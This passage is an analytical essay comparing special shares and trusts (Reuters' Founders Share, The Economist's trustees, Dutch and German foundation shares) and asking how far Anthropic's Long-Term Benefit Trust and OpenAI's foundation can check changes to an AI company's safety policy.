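The plan would pass by 60 million votes to 30 million without the Founders Share. The share's extra votes mean that the buyer's shares hardly matter and the other shareholders decide. But if most of them supported the buyer, the trustees could only add to the buyer's majority or abstain.

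Under the second trigger, the share company can issue a "control notice" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an unapproved person has acquired or is trying to acquire 30% of the voting shares, and it concludes that the multiplied votes are not enough to uphold the Trust Principles. According to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the share company's votes, alone or together with those of approved persons, will then generally be enough to cancel out the buyer's votes or form a majority.

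The charter also makes it hard to hide a stake. Any director who suspects that someone has crossed a threshold must report it, and the trustees can have the company demand a declaration from a shareholder. A shareholder who doesn't answer within 14 days counts as an unapproved buyer. A meeting that will consider a resolution on which the Founders Share can vote has no quorum unless the share company attends.

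The share company also has vetoes that apply whoever owns Thomson Reuters. Without its written consent, Thomson Reuters may not change the Founders Share's rights, issue most new kinds of voting share, wind itself up, or sell Reuters to an outsider, and Reuters may not make a material acquisition or disposal. Ratifying a breach of the Founders Share provisions also requires the share company's written consent, so a majority can't approve one afterwards on its own.

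These triggers depend on observable share stakes and corporate transactions, not on what Reuters publishes. If its news became biased under its present owner, the Founders Share would gain no votes. The trustees would have to rely on the deed, in which the company promises to use its "best endeavours" to ensure compliance with the principles.

### Who chooses the trustees

The share company had fifteen directors in March 2026, from politics, diplomacy, journalism and business, and from every inhabited continent. They serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. A nomination committee proposes candidates to the existing directors, who make the appointments.

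The committee is designed so that Thomson Reuters, which has one representative, can't dominate it. The share company's chair and deputy chair are members, and the chair appoints three more. Press organisations from Britain and Australia fill other seats. Two more members, historically judges of the European Court of Human Rights, are appointed in consultation with that court and help assess whether candidates are suitable.

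A share that relies on outside bodies may outlast them. New Zealand's press association wound down its business in 2012. Australia's press association sold its newswire in 2020 to a new organisation, which took over the association's right to name a committee member. Under the deed, a press organisation loses its seat if it becomes insolvent, changes hands or leaves the news business. An AI company that asked a university or research charity to choose trustees would need a similar rule.

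Thomson Reuters pays the trustees' fees and expenses, including the cost of going to court to enforce the principles. It must pay on demand, even if it claims that the share company owes it something. Each trustee can also enforce the deed personally. The company must brief the trustees regularly and tell them about any event that might breach the principles. These terms would help a trust that had no money of its own, although its trustees would still depend on the company to report its own failings.

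The board of the share company must meet at least twice a year. Consent is valid only if the trustees pass a resolution and two of them sign a certificate, so silence never counts as approval. The trustees can pass a resolution in writing between meetings.

### Thomson's purchase of Reuters

The Thomson merger was the hardest test of the Founders Share. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, controlled Thomson and would own a little over half of the combined group, far above the 15% threshold. With that many votes, the family would be a single interest in any ordinary sense.

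The share company accepted the deal on conditions. Woodbridge signed a support agreement promising to back the Trust Principles and vote accordingly. In return, the share company "irrevocably designated" Woodbridge as an approved person, an exemption that lasts only while members of the Thomson family, their companies or their trusts control Woodbridge.

Because of the exemption, the Founders Share cannot be used against Woodbridge, the owner most able to influence Reuters. Woodbridge now has about 70% of the common shares. If an unapproved buyer acquired 15%, the charter would multiply Woodbridge's votes by 100 along with everyone else's. The buyer could hardly reach 30% unless Woodbridge sold shares. In practice, the voting rights mostly restrict whom Woodbridge can sell to.

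The case against the trustees is that they let one family take control of a company whose principles forbade it, and gave up the right to change their minds. In their defence, they got a written promise from an owner that might otherwise have had no obligation to follow the principles, and Reuters became part of a larger and richer group. Both arguments have force, but the promise seems worth less than the right to outvote Woodbridge, because the trustees would have to prove in court that Woodbridge had broken it.

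### The Refinitiv sale

In January 2018 Thomson Reuters agreed to sell 55% of its Financial & Risk business, which supplied data and trading systems to banks, to funds managed by the private-equity firm Blackstone. The business became Refinitiv. The sale closed that October and brought in about $17 billion.

The Trust Principles used to say that Thomson Reuters must never pass into the hands of one interest and must supply unbiased news. The company, Woodbridge and the share company agreed to replace "Thomson Reuters" with "Reuters" in both principles, which narrowed them to the news business just as the company was selling control of its largest division.

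In the same agreements, the parties revised the share company's consent rights and signed a contract to support Reuters. Under a 2020 version of that contract, Reuters must remain a separate business with access to capital. It must also invest all the licence fees from a long-term news contract with Refinitiv, which now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group. The contract cannot be changed to reduce the annual fee or alter any term about the Trust Principles without the trustees' written consent.

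This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants to stop a company from loosening its safety policy, because the trustees agreed to loosen the protected text. But in exchange for broad language about the whole group, they got vetoes and money that protect the newsroom, which was probably what the wartime signatories cared about most. Journalists can be more confident of a guaranteed income than of a sentence about factions. An AI trust could face the same choice if the company offered it a precise veto over one dangerous kind of model in exchange for its vague veto over safety in general.

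Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who then chaired the share company, described the trustees' role as one of persuasion in a talk covered by The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014). He said they try to keep up a dialogue so that people throughout the organisation know the principles, and that their relationship with the company rests on mutual trust. He added that they are not "some kind of a committee that receives complaints" and judges them. This may suit a newsroom, where journalists already value independence, but a reader who thinks Reuters has become biased can't expect a ruling from the trustees.

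### The Economist's trust shares

The Economist's arrangement dates from 1928, when a newspaper group that later became part of Pearson, the British publisher, bought half of the magazine and independent investors bought the rest. The trustees' shares carry no ordinary votes or dividends. The trustees must approve the appointments of the magazine's editor and the company's chairman, and any transfer of the A and B special shares, which elect the directors. According to BriefGlance's *A New Guardian for The Economist*, the trustees also have ultimate power over the editor's removal. These powers are class rights in a British company, so they have the same protection as a minister's golden share.

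The company also limits the power of its large shareholders directly. The Irish Times' *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026) reports that no shareholder, or group acting together, can cast more than 20% of the votes. According to Semafor's *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, the company's articles also prevent anyone from owning more than 50% of the shares. The two largest owners could therefore cast at most 40% of the votes between them, or 20% if they acted together. A Delaware charter could include a similar limit, since the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a cap on each stockholder's votes in *Providence & Worcester v. Baker* (1977).

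In 2015 Pearson sold its half of The Economist Group for £469 million. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, bought most of it, including all the B shares, and the group bought back the rest. The deal raised Exor's stake to 43.4% and made it the largest shareholder. As part of the restructuring, the group adopted the 20% voting cap, so Exor has less than half the votes its stake would normally carry.

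The second seller was Lynn Forester de Rothschild, whose family held about 27% of the company, including shares with 20% of the votes. Semafor reports that she decided to sell after failing to persuade the company to aim for higher profit margins and larger dividends. Her family missed its own January deadline for a sale, which led people to ask whether the price was too high and whether the trustees could agree on a buyer.

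In March 2026 Stephen Smith, a Canadian who made his fortune in mortgages, agreed to buy the stake. The deal needed approval from the board and, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Canadian billionaire buys 27% stake in The Economist* (2026), from four independent trustees. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Rothschild family sells 27% stake in The Economist to Canadian billionaire* (2026), his company promised that the magazine's strategy and operations would "continue unaffected". He completed the purchase on 23 April, about five weeks after the announcement, according to The Economist Group's *Stephen Smith and Smith Financial Corporation acquire minority stake in The Economist* (2026), so the trustees must have consented.

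The stake evidently could still be sold despite the restrictions. Before the auction, Reporter.gr's *Προς πώληση το 20% του Economist προς 400 εκατ. λίρες*, citing Bloomberg, gave an expected price of £200 million to £400 million. Scottish Financial Review later valued the holding at roughly £402 million, though the parties kept the price secret. A famous magazine may attract buyers who want prestige as much as control, so an AI company shouldn't assume that its investors would accept similar restrictions as readily. Thomson Reuters warns its shareholders that the Founders Share may limit the price investors are willing to pay.

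### A principle or an appointment

| | Reuters | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A company with fifteen directors | Four trustees |
| Largest owner | Woodbridge, with about 70% of the shares and votes | Exor, with 43.4% of the shares and at most 20% of the votes |
| Choice of editor | The company must consult the trustees | The trustees must approve |
| New large owners | The Founders Share gains votes if an unapproved buyer passes 15% or seeks 30% | The trustees must approve transfers of the A and B shares |

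The Economist's veto over the editor is much easier to enforce than the Reuters principles. The appointment of a new editor is public, and a court would only have to decide whether the trustees had approved it. To show that Thomson Reuters had failed to preserve its freedom from bias, the trustees would need to examine a large body of reporting and then prove that the company had not tried hard enough. The directors could cite their other legal duties in reply, because their promise to have regard to the principles is subject to those duties. The Founders Share's ownership triggers are also easy to enforce, but they protect against bias only if the threat comes from a new owner.

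Controlling the editor's appointment also saves the trustees work, because they judge one candidate every several years and the editor makes the daily decisions about what to print. If the owners can't dismiss the editor without the trustees' approval, the editor can refuse an owner's request without risking the job.

The trustees can reject a candidate for editor but can't appoint their own, so a determined board could keep proposing people it likes. They can also do little about an editor who turns out badly unless the board wants a change too. The board also sets the budget, and can use it to weaken a magazine without changing its editorial line.

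An AI company could copy this by giving a trust a veto over the appointment and removal of its safety chief, the person who decides whether a model meets the safety policy. The trustees would not need to understand every technical revision, and the safety chief could report a failed test without fear of being fired. But unlike an editor, whose authority over the magazine is well established, a safety chief has only the authority the company grants, so the chief executive could leave the safety chief in post and give the release decision to someone else. The veto would therefore also have to cover changes to the job's powers, and probably to its access to staff and computing resources.

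### How much credit the shares deserve

Neither group of trustees is publicly known to have refused a buyer or an editor, and the Founders Share's extra votes do not appear to have decided any shareholder vote since 1984. The shares may have deterred buyers, or few buyers may have been interested. Reuters and The Economist had other reasons to stay independent. Their customers pay for news they can trust, and their journalists would probably resist an owner who interfered.

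The negotiations are better evidence of the share's influence than the absence of takeovers is. Woodbridge had no obvious reason to sign a promise about its votes unless the share company could obstruct the transaction. The trustees were also a party to the 2018 agreement on the Refinitiv sale and obtained specific protections for Reuters. In both cases the share gave them a role in the negotiations, although the owners still got the transactions they wanted.

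At The Economist, the voting cap may matter as much as the trust shares. Rothschild's group held more than a quarter of the company and still couldn't get the dividends she wanted, and there is no sign that the trustees had to intervene. Because ownership is spread out, the trustees rarely face an owner strong enough to fight them. The Reuters trustees, by contrast, face one family that can elect the whole board of Thomson Reuters.

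## Foundation-held shares in the Netherlands and Germany

Dutch and German companies often give special shares to a foundation, a legal entity with a stated purpose and no owners. Dutch companies do this in two ways, mainly to keep out unwelcome buyers. A priority share gives the foundation standing rights, such as choosing the candidates for the board. A preference-share option lets the foundation quickly acquire up to about half the votes. In Germany, some companies give a foundation about 1% of the votes and a veto meant to keep the company permanently independent.

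Like the company that holds the Reuters Founders Share, a Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has no shareholders whom a bidder could buy out. Chazen and Werdmuller (2015), in *The Dutch Poison Pill*, explain that its board often picks its new members and is accountable to nobody, although a court can remove directors in rare cases. The board also decides whether to amend the foundation's articles. An AI company that gave a safety veto to such a foundation would need to make sure the board couldn't rewrite the foundation's purpose.

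*Repurposing Institutions*, by De Jong, Jonker and colleagues, traces these foundations back to the trust offices that have repackaged securities for Dutch investors since the late seventeenth century. From the 1930s, the trust offices mainly shielded company directors from shareholders and hostile takeovers. A safety veto has to restrain directors, so the Dutch experience is a precedent to use with some care.

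### Akzo Nobel's priority shares

The paint maker AkzoNobel created its priority shares in 1926, and a foundation holds all 48 of them. According to a company fact sheet, the foundation can make binding nominations for the management board and the supervisory board that oversees it. The foundation must also approve any change to the articles of association.

When a nomination is binding, shareholders can choose only among the foundation's candidates. Dutch law lets them set the nomination aside with two-thirds of the votes cast, if those votes represent more than half of the issued capital. They have no similar power to change the articles without the foundation's approval.

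The four directors of Akzo Nobel's foundation all sit on the company's supervisory board. This mattered in the spring of 2017, when Akzo Nobel's boards rejected three unsolicited takeover proposals from the American paint company PPG. The investment firm Elliott (2017) called the last rejection a "flagrant breach" of the boards' duties. Elliott and other investors asked for a shareholder meeting to dismiss the chairman, Antony Burgmans. The Wall Street Journal's *Elliott Petitions Court on Akzo Nobel* pointed out that Burgmans was also a director of the foundation. Even if Elliott had won the vote, the foundation's other directors could have chosen the candidates to replace him.

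The Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam, refused to order the meeting. XBMA's *Dutch Update* reports that the court treated the response to a takeover proposal as part of the company's strategy, which the board decides. The board did not have to consult shareholders first but had to account to them afterwards. PPG withdrew within days. Elliott lost a second case that summer and then settled with the company, as Oxford Law Blogs' *The second episode in the AkzoNobel saga* (2017) recounts.

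The foundation never had to use its priority shares against PPG. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2017), the shares made it practically impossible to overthrow the supervisory board, which may have discouraged PPG from making a hostile bid. But PPG had other reasons to withdraw. The court had just sided with the board, and a hostile bidder can't inspect the target's internal records before buying.

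The shares would have been a poor check on Akzo Nobel's board, because its members would have been asking themselves for consent. A priority share at an AI company would have the same defect if the company's directors controlled the foundation that held it.

### How a foundation buys half the votes

To set up the preference-share option, a company first authorises preference shares in its articles, with full voting rights and a small fixed dividend. Shareholders then allow the board to issue them, often before the company is listed. The company sets up a foundation and signs a contract that lets the foundation take the shares whenever the foundation decides the company's continuity or interests are threatened.

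To exercise the option, the foundation must pay at least 25% of the shares' par value, which can be far below the market price. It borrows the money from a bank and uses the dividend to pay the interest.

The telecoms company KPN and the drug maker Mylan are two examples. The KPN figures come from the financial regulator's register (AFM, *Koninklijke KPN N.V.*). The number of Mylan preference shares comes from Mylan (2015), and the price below assumes that they had the same one-cent nominal value as Mylan's ordinary shares.

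| | KPN, August 2013 | Mylan, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 4,270,254,664 | About 490 million |
| Preference shares issued | 4,258,098,272 | 488,388,431 |
| Nominal value per share | €0.24 | €0.01 |
| Price paid per share (25%) | €0.06 | €0.0025 |
| Total price | About €255 million | About €1.2 million |
| Foundation's share of the votes | 49.9% | 49.9% |

A bidder would have needed more than 99.7% of KPN's ordinary shares to outvote the foundation. In practice the foundation would have had a clear majority at most meetings, because many shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 70% of the ordinary shares had voted, the foundation would have cast almost 59% of the votes.

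The foundation paid six cents for each vote while the bidder was offering €2.40 for an ordinary share. In January 2014, KPN's shareholders approved a cut in the nominal value to make the defence cheaper, according to KPN (2014). The nominal value is now four cents, so the same number of preference shares would cost about €43 million.

The foundation can also keep its option after shareholders stop supporting the arrangement. KPN granted its foundation the option in 1994, when the Dutch state first sold shares in the company. *Agreements with KPN*, from Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, explains that in April 2006 the shareholders refused to renew the board's authority to issue preference shares. KPN therefore lost its right to place such shares with the foundation, but the foundation kept its option.

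### The bids for KPN and Mylan

The Mexican telecoms company América Móvil announced its bid for KPN on 9 August 2013. Four days later the foundation expressed concern, and on 29 August it took the preference shares. In its press release, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013) objected that América Móvil had not consulted KPN before announcing the bid or tried to agree on a merger protocol. Such a protocol would normally cover matters like jobs, strategy and infrastructure. The foundation also stressed that it would hold the shares only temporarily.

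Dutch law doesn't require a bidder to agree on a merger protocol, and Chazen and Werdmuller note that América Móvil was still talking to KPN's boards, unions and the government. They report that some people saw the foundation's move as a way to strengthen KPN's negotiating position. América Móvil withdrew its €7.2 billion offer in October. DutchNews' *América Móvil drops efforts to take over KPN* (2013) quotes the company's complaint that the foundation had acted "to the detriment of KPN shareholders" who wanted to sell. A foundation spokesman replied that it had only tried to help the negotiations, according to Fierce Wireless' *América Móvil withdraws bid for KPN*. América Móvil also said that KPN had refused further talks without a higher offer, so the foundation was probably not the only obstacle.

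In November the foundation asked KPN to cancel the shares. The shareholders agreed in January, and on 21 March 2014 KPN (2014) announced the cancellation and the repayment of the foundation's money. The foundation had held half the votes for less than seven months. AFM's *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN* shows that on 21 March the foundation again had an option, this time on 4,270,254,663 shares, one fewer than the number of ordinary shares.

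Mylan, an American company, became Dutch through a merger in early 2015. On 3 April it granted its foundation an option to buy its shares, shortly before the Israeli drug maker Teva made an unsolicited bid. The foundation exercised the option on 23 July. Drug Store News' *Dutch foundation exercises full call option on Mylan shares* (2015) reports the foundation's argument that a takeover by Teva would damage competition in generic drugs. This argument concerned the public as well as Mylan's future, so a foundation can have wider aims than a company's survival.

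Mylan's shareholders were also about to vote on buying Perrigo, another drug company. The purchase was partly a defence against Teva, which owned about 4.6% of Mylan and could have voted against it. The foundation promised to use its votes only to "create a level playing field", according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mylan Uses Dutch Foundation to Thwart Teva's Takeover Bid*. Four days after the foundation took the shares, Teva announced that it would buy Allergan's generics business and drop its bid for Mylan. In September the foundation told Mylan that the threat had passed and asked it to cancel the shares, according to Mylan (2015).

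Neither bidder asked a court to cancel the shares, so Chazen and Werdmuller considered it untested whether a foundation could block a bid that most ordinary shareholders supported.

### Limits on the Dutch defence

The Dutch Supreme Court set out the general test in 2003 in a case about the property company Rodamco North America (RNA). RNA had issued shares to a friendly foundation to offset the votes of Westfield, an Australian shopping-centre group that had bought a large stake. The court held that a board may use such a defence if it can reasonably consider the defence necessary to protect the company's continuity and stakeholders. The defence can preserve the status quo while the board talks to the new shareholder and considers alternatives. It must be an adequate and proportionate response to the threat, and in principle it can't last indefinitely. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026*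 (2026) still gives necessity and proportionality as the test.

The option's wording can also limit when a foundation may take shares. In 2007, two activist shareholders in the engineering group Stork wanted to replace its supervisory board so that the company would sell some businesses. The foundation took its preference shares to stop them, but the option agreement covered only hostile bidders and corporate raiders. The Enterprise Chamber ruled that Stork had to cancel the shares. It also stopped the activists from replacing the board and appointed three neutral directors, who helped the two sides reach a settlement.

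Shareholders had less success at ASM International, which makes equipment for producing computer chips. They wanted new management and a new strategy, and the foundation used its option against them. The Enterprise Chamber ordered an inquiry into the company and the foundation, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision in 2010. It held that the board sets strategy and doesn't have to negotiate it with shareholders beforehand, and that the Enterprise Chamber could not review the foundation's conduct in that kind of proceeding. Legal commentators criticised the second holding, which may partly reflect how the parties argued the case. The proportionality test gives shareholders little protection if they can't get a court to apply it to the foundation.

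Takeover rules set a firmer limit on a foundation's holding. Anyone who gains 30% of the votes in a Dutch listed company must normally offer to buy all the other shares. A protective foundation is exempt after a hostile bid, but Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Tactics* explains that it may keep more than 30% for at most two years. The exemption applies only when there is a takeover bid, so it wouldn't help a foundation that wanted half the votes because the company's board had loosened a policy.

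Since May 2021, boards of Dutch listed companies have also had a defence that doesn't involve issuing preference shares to a foundation. A board can invoke a statutory response period of up to 250 days if shareholders try to change its membership, or someone makes a bid without its agreement, and it considers the move substantially contrary to the company's interests. During that period, shareholders can't appoint or dismiss directors without the board's cooperation. The board must consult shareholders and other stakeholders, and holders of at least 3% of the capital can ask the Enterprise Chamber to end the period early.

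Most published counts of Dutch defences are old. *Dutch blue chip firms 'well protected' against hostile takeovers* (DutchNews, 2013) reported that 17 of the 25 companies in the main Amsterdam share index could use a friendly foundation in this way. In 2026, Chambers still describes the preference-share option as the most common defence. *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (Cornelisse, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) also lists binding nominations among the common defences, but companies can have those without a priority share. A reliable current count of either device would require checking each company's articles.

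### The German veto share

Some German founders want their company to stay independent after they leave, without giving it to a charity. One option is steward ownership, in which the people who run the business hold the votes but can't sell them for profit, and the company uses most of its profits for its purpose.

A veto share protects these rules. Purpose, an organisation that promotes steward ownership, describes a model in which the stewards hold 99% of the votes and an independent nonprofit holds 1%. The nonprofit can veto changes to the articles or other actions that would affect the principles of steward ownership, including a sale of the company.

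Shareholders in a German private company can normally amend its articles with three-quarters of the votes cast, so the 1% of votes isn't enough to block an amendment. The veto has to come from a separate consent requirement, as it did for the Class S share.

The search engine Ecosia, based in Berlin, uses its profits for tree planting and other climate projects. According to Purpose, its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner considered turning it into a nonprofit or setting up their own foundation, but wanted more freedom and lower costs. In 2018 they gave the Purpose Foundation a veto share instead. Nobody now has a right to Ecosia's profits or to the proceeds of a sale. In Ecosia's *Trees not profits*, Kroll thanked the co-owner for effectively giving up his right to get any of his investment back. An AI company that has raised billions of dollars could hardly ask its investors to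 do the same.

The Purpose Foundation holds veto shares in many companies, whose entrepreneurs elect a council. According to Purpose, the foundation can't change the principles of steward ownership without the council's consent. This makes it harder for the foundation's directors to weaken the principles on their own. But if several AI companies gave their safety vetoes to one foundation, a council of company representatives would be risky because the companies might all want looser rules at once.

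The model has also reached Delaware. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes PBCs with two main classes of stock, in which managers hold all the votes, investors hold all the economic rights, and an independent foundation holds a veto over critical decisions. The veto addresses a weakness of the PBC form, which otherwise lets the owners turn the company back into an ordinary corporation (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024).

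### Temporary and permanent protection

The Dutch preference share would be a poor way to stop an AI company from loosening its safety policy. It could keep out a buyer who planned to loosen the policy, but the foundation would have to give up most of its votes within two years. The share gives the foundation no veto over management decisions, so if the existing board loosened the policy, the foundation could at most try to replace the directors. A court might not accept that the company's continuity was under threat.

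A priority share or veto share fits the task better, because its holder's right is permanent and doesn't depend on a takeover bid. The holder can keep a stated purpose in the articles by refusing to approve a change. However, the known examples protect rules about ownership, profits and board seats, which rarely change. A safety policy may need revision several times a year, so its veto holder would have much more work than the Purpose Foundation has with Ecosia.

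Investors object that these shares let directors hold on to power at shareholders' expense. VEB (2014), the Dutch shareholders' association, made this complaint about the preference-share foundations, and it applies even more strongly to Akzo Nobel's priority shares. Defenders reply that a company must also consider employees, customers and others, and that the foundations intervene only briefly. The board of Foundation Preference Shares B KPN accepts part of the criticism, stating in its *Policy of the Foundation* that it considers it undesirable for management to ignore a shift in shareholder power for long. Defenders of a permanent veto can't argue that the intervention is brief, so they need to show that the holder is independent of the directors and that the veto covers only a few decisions.

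Investors also lose the chance of a takeover premium, as with the British golden shares. Later investors can pay less for their shares to compensate, but the company then raises less money. The venture fund Variant accepts in *AI Governance* that a mission veto makes a company harder to finance and reduces the number of possible buyers. It thinks investors will accept a veto over a defined list of actions more readily than an open-ended one. A veto limited to the safety policy would also let investors receive profits and sell their shares, unlike the full German model.

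Variant also cites research by Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann finding that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable companies and survive longer. This is some evidence against the fear that a company will stagnate if investors can't take it over. But those foundations controlled their companies, which may also have differed in other ways from investor-owned ones, so the findings are only indirect evidence about a foundation with a single veto.

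## What the special shares at Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both use special shares to let another body choose directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the whole board of the company that runs OpenAI's business. Neither company is known to have issued a share with a veto over its safety policy. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, but that power doesn't come from a share.

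### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, the final prospectus offered the public 980 million Class A shares at $83 each. Anthropic has four other share classes, which it did not offer to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus of 26 October, describes all five classes.

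| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including on directors whom the trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board | None |
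| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

Some of Anthropic's large owners hold Class N shares, which carry no vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among the holders. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million of these shares, or roughly 5% of the company. A Class N share generally converts to a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

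Classes F and T are used mainly to elect directors, whereas a golden share lets its holder veto decisions. They resemble golden shares in that each class consists of one share with no economic value.

### The founders' 50.1%

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. It always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so its number of votes rises when Anthropic issues more voting stock. If the other shares had 10 billion votes in total, Class F would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued 2 billion more Class A shares, Class F would have about 12.05 billion.

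Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Four founders can therefore direct it, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do so alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also personally own about 1.7 billion Class A shares in total, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and can vote those as they like.

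Anthropic added the founders' share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the S-1 and finds that the first left control with the trust. Founder LLC can now supply by itself the stockholder majority needed for an ordinary charter amendment. The directors the trust elects can still stop an amendment by declining to propose it, but they would decide as directors, and the trust has no right to decide for them.

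Class F has no fixed end date. Its wind-down begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews, a 450-day period then starts, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Class A stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the board will also divide at that point into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove such directors only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something similar, but a charter can provide otherwise. Unless Anthropic's charter does so for the Class T directors, the trust could no longer dismiss a director just for loosening the safety policy.

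### What the trust can do

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose a new model fails a safety test, and the three other directors and two of the trust-elected (Class T) directors vote to drop the test. If the trustees disagree, they can't cancel the decision, but they can remove the two Class T directors who voted for it and elect replacements. The new board could then restore the test by four votes to three.

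This could happen quickly because the trust is the only holder of its class and could normally act by signing a written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids that. However, the trustees would first have to learn of the vote and find two qualified people willing to serve, and Anthropic could release the model in the meantime. The new directors might also agree with the old board.

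The Class T directors, whom the trust appoints, have a majority of one, so if one of them sides with the other three directors, the rest are outvoted. Zvi Mowshowitz also cautions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the rules for one of the trust's seats are more complicated than for the others.

The trust has less power over the company's managers than over its directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

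The same announcement said that Class T stock came with "protective provisions", by which Anthropic meant a right to receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In a venture-capital charter, the phrase means vetoes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, also describes advance notice of key board actions. The trustees can use the notice to question the directors or prepare to replace them, but not to stop the action.

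| Decision | The trust's formal role |
|---|---|
| Electing or removing Class T directors | Decides alone |
| Electing the other directors | None |
| Actions that could significantly alter the company | Advance notice, under the terms announced in 2023 |
| A charter amendment that would harm Class T's own rights | Consent by default, subject to any override in the share's terms |
| Other charter amendments | None |
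| Hiring or dismissing the chief executive | None; the board decides |
| Changing the Responsible Scaling Policy | Consultation |
| Releasing a model | No veto |

The only consent right in the table comes from Delaware's automatic class vote, which protects the trust's power to elect directors. That vote doesn't cover the safety policy because the policy is not a right of the Class T share. Fox's Class A stockholders had no say over officers' liability for the same reason.

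The trustees' backgrounds also affect how well they could judge a technical change. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They seem well suited to choosing directors, which is most of what the share lets them do. They would need expert staff to exercise a veto over revisions to the policy.

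### Whether stockholders can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust with "failsafe" provisions that, according to its 2023 announcement, let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had published neither the details of these provisions nor any evidence that the trust could do something stockholders disliked.

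The critic later obtained *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* from the State of Delaware. The main new information in it was the voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers. One alternative was approval by 85% of the voting stock. The rules also included a 75% vote of the board, which would take six of today's seven directors, so at least three of the trust's four appointees would have to agree. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

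When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune describes a paper that uses the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that such guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they set out to do. A reasonable argument for an override is that it lets the owners remove a guardian who has gone wrong. But the owners decide whether that has happened, so they can also remove a guardian who is doing the job.

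The October 2026 filing changed who could use the override. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. On another reading, the Class T share can't be converted into ordinary stock unless the trust consents.

Both readings can be right, because conversion and amendment are separate procedures. The trust might be able to refuse a conversion and still lose its powers through a vote to amend the charter. But Delaware's automatic class vote would normally let the trust block such an amendment. An override that works without the trust's consent therefore has to be in the share's own terms, such as a clause that ends the trust's powers after a specified vote. The stockholder in *Greenmont* lost its veto in a similar way, through a conversion that the charter had always allowed.

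Class E fits Mowshowitz's reading. The founders already have a majority on ordinary questions, so a separate employee vote is useful only if some decisions require more than the founders' approval. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, said the employees' stock would supply tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Mowshowitz, employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

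If he is right, the override has become easier to use in one respect. Reaching 85% of the voting stock would have required support from a wide range of investors, while seven founders and a group of employees at the same company could agree on a change within days. But outside investors could no longer remove the trust over the founders' objection, which was possible, at least in theory, if 85% of the stock sufficed.

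The charter that Anthropic filed with Delaware determines what vote is needed to override the trust and whether the trust must agree. None of these accounts settles either point. Mowshowitz was reading the October draft, and Libnanews, describing the final prospectus, reports only that Class T has its own conditions for amendment. Until someone shows from the charter's wording that the trust's consent is necessary, an outsider should assume that the founders and employees can override the trust without it.

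Class F and Class E will eventually end together, so this route should close when most of the founders have left. The trust's share, Class T, has no expiry date, but The Standard reports that the filing also provides for it to disappear, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If that happened, the company would still have its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors would still have to weigh that purpose against profit, but the trust would no longer choose most of them.

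### What the trust agreement leaves open

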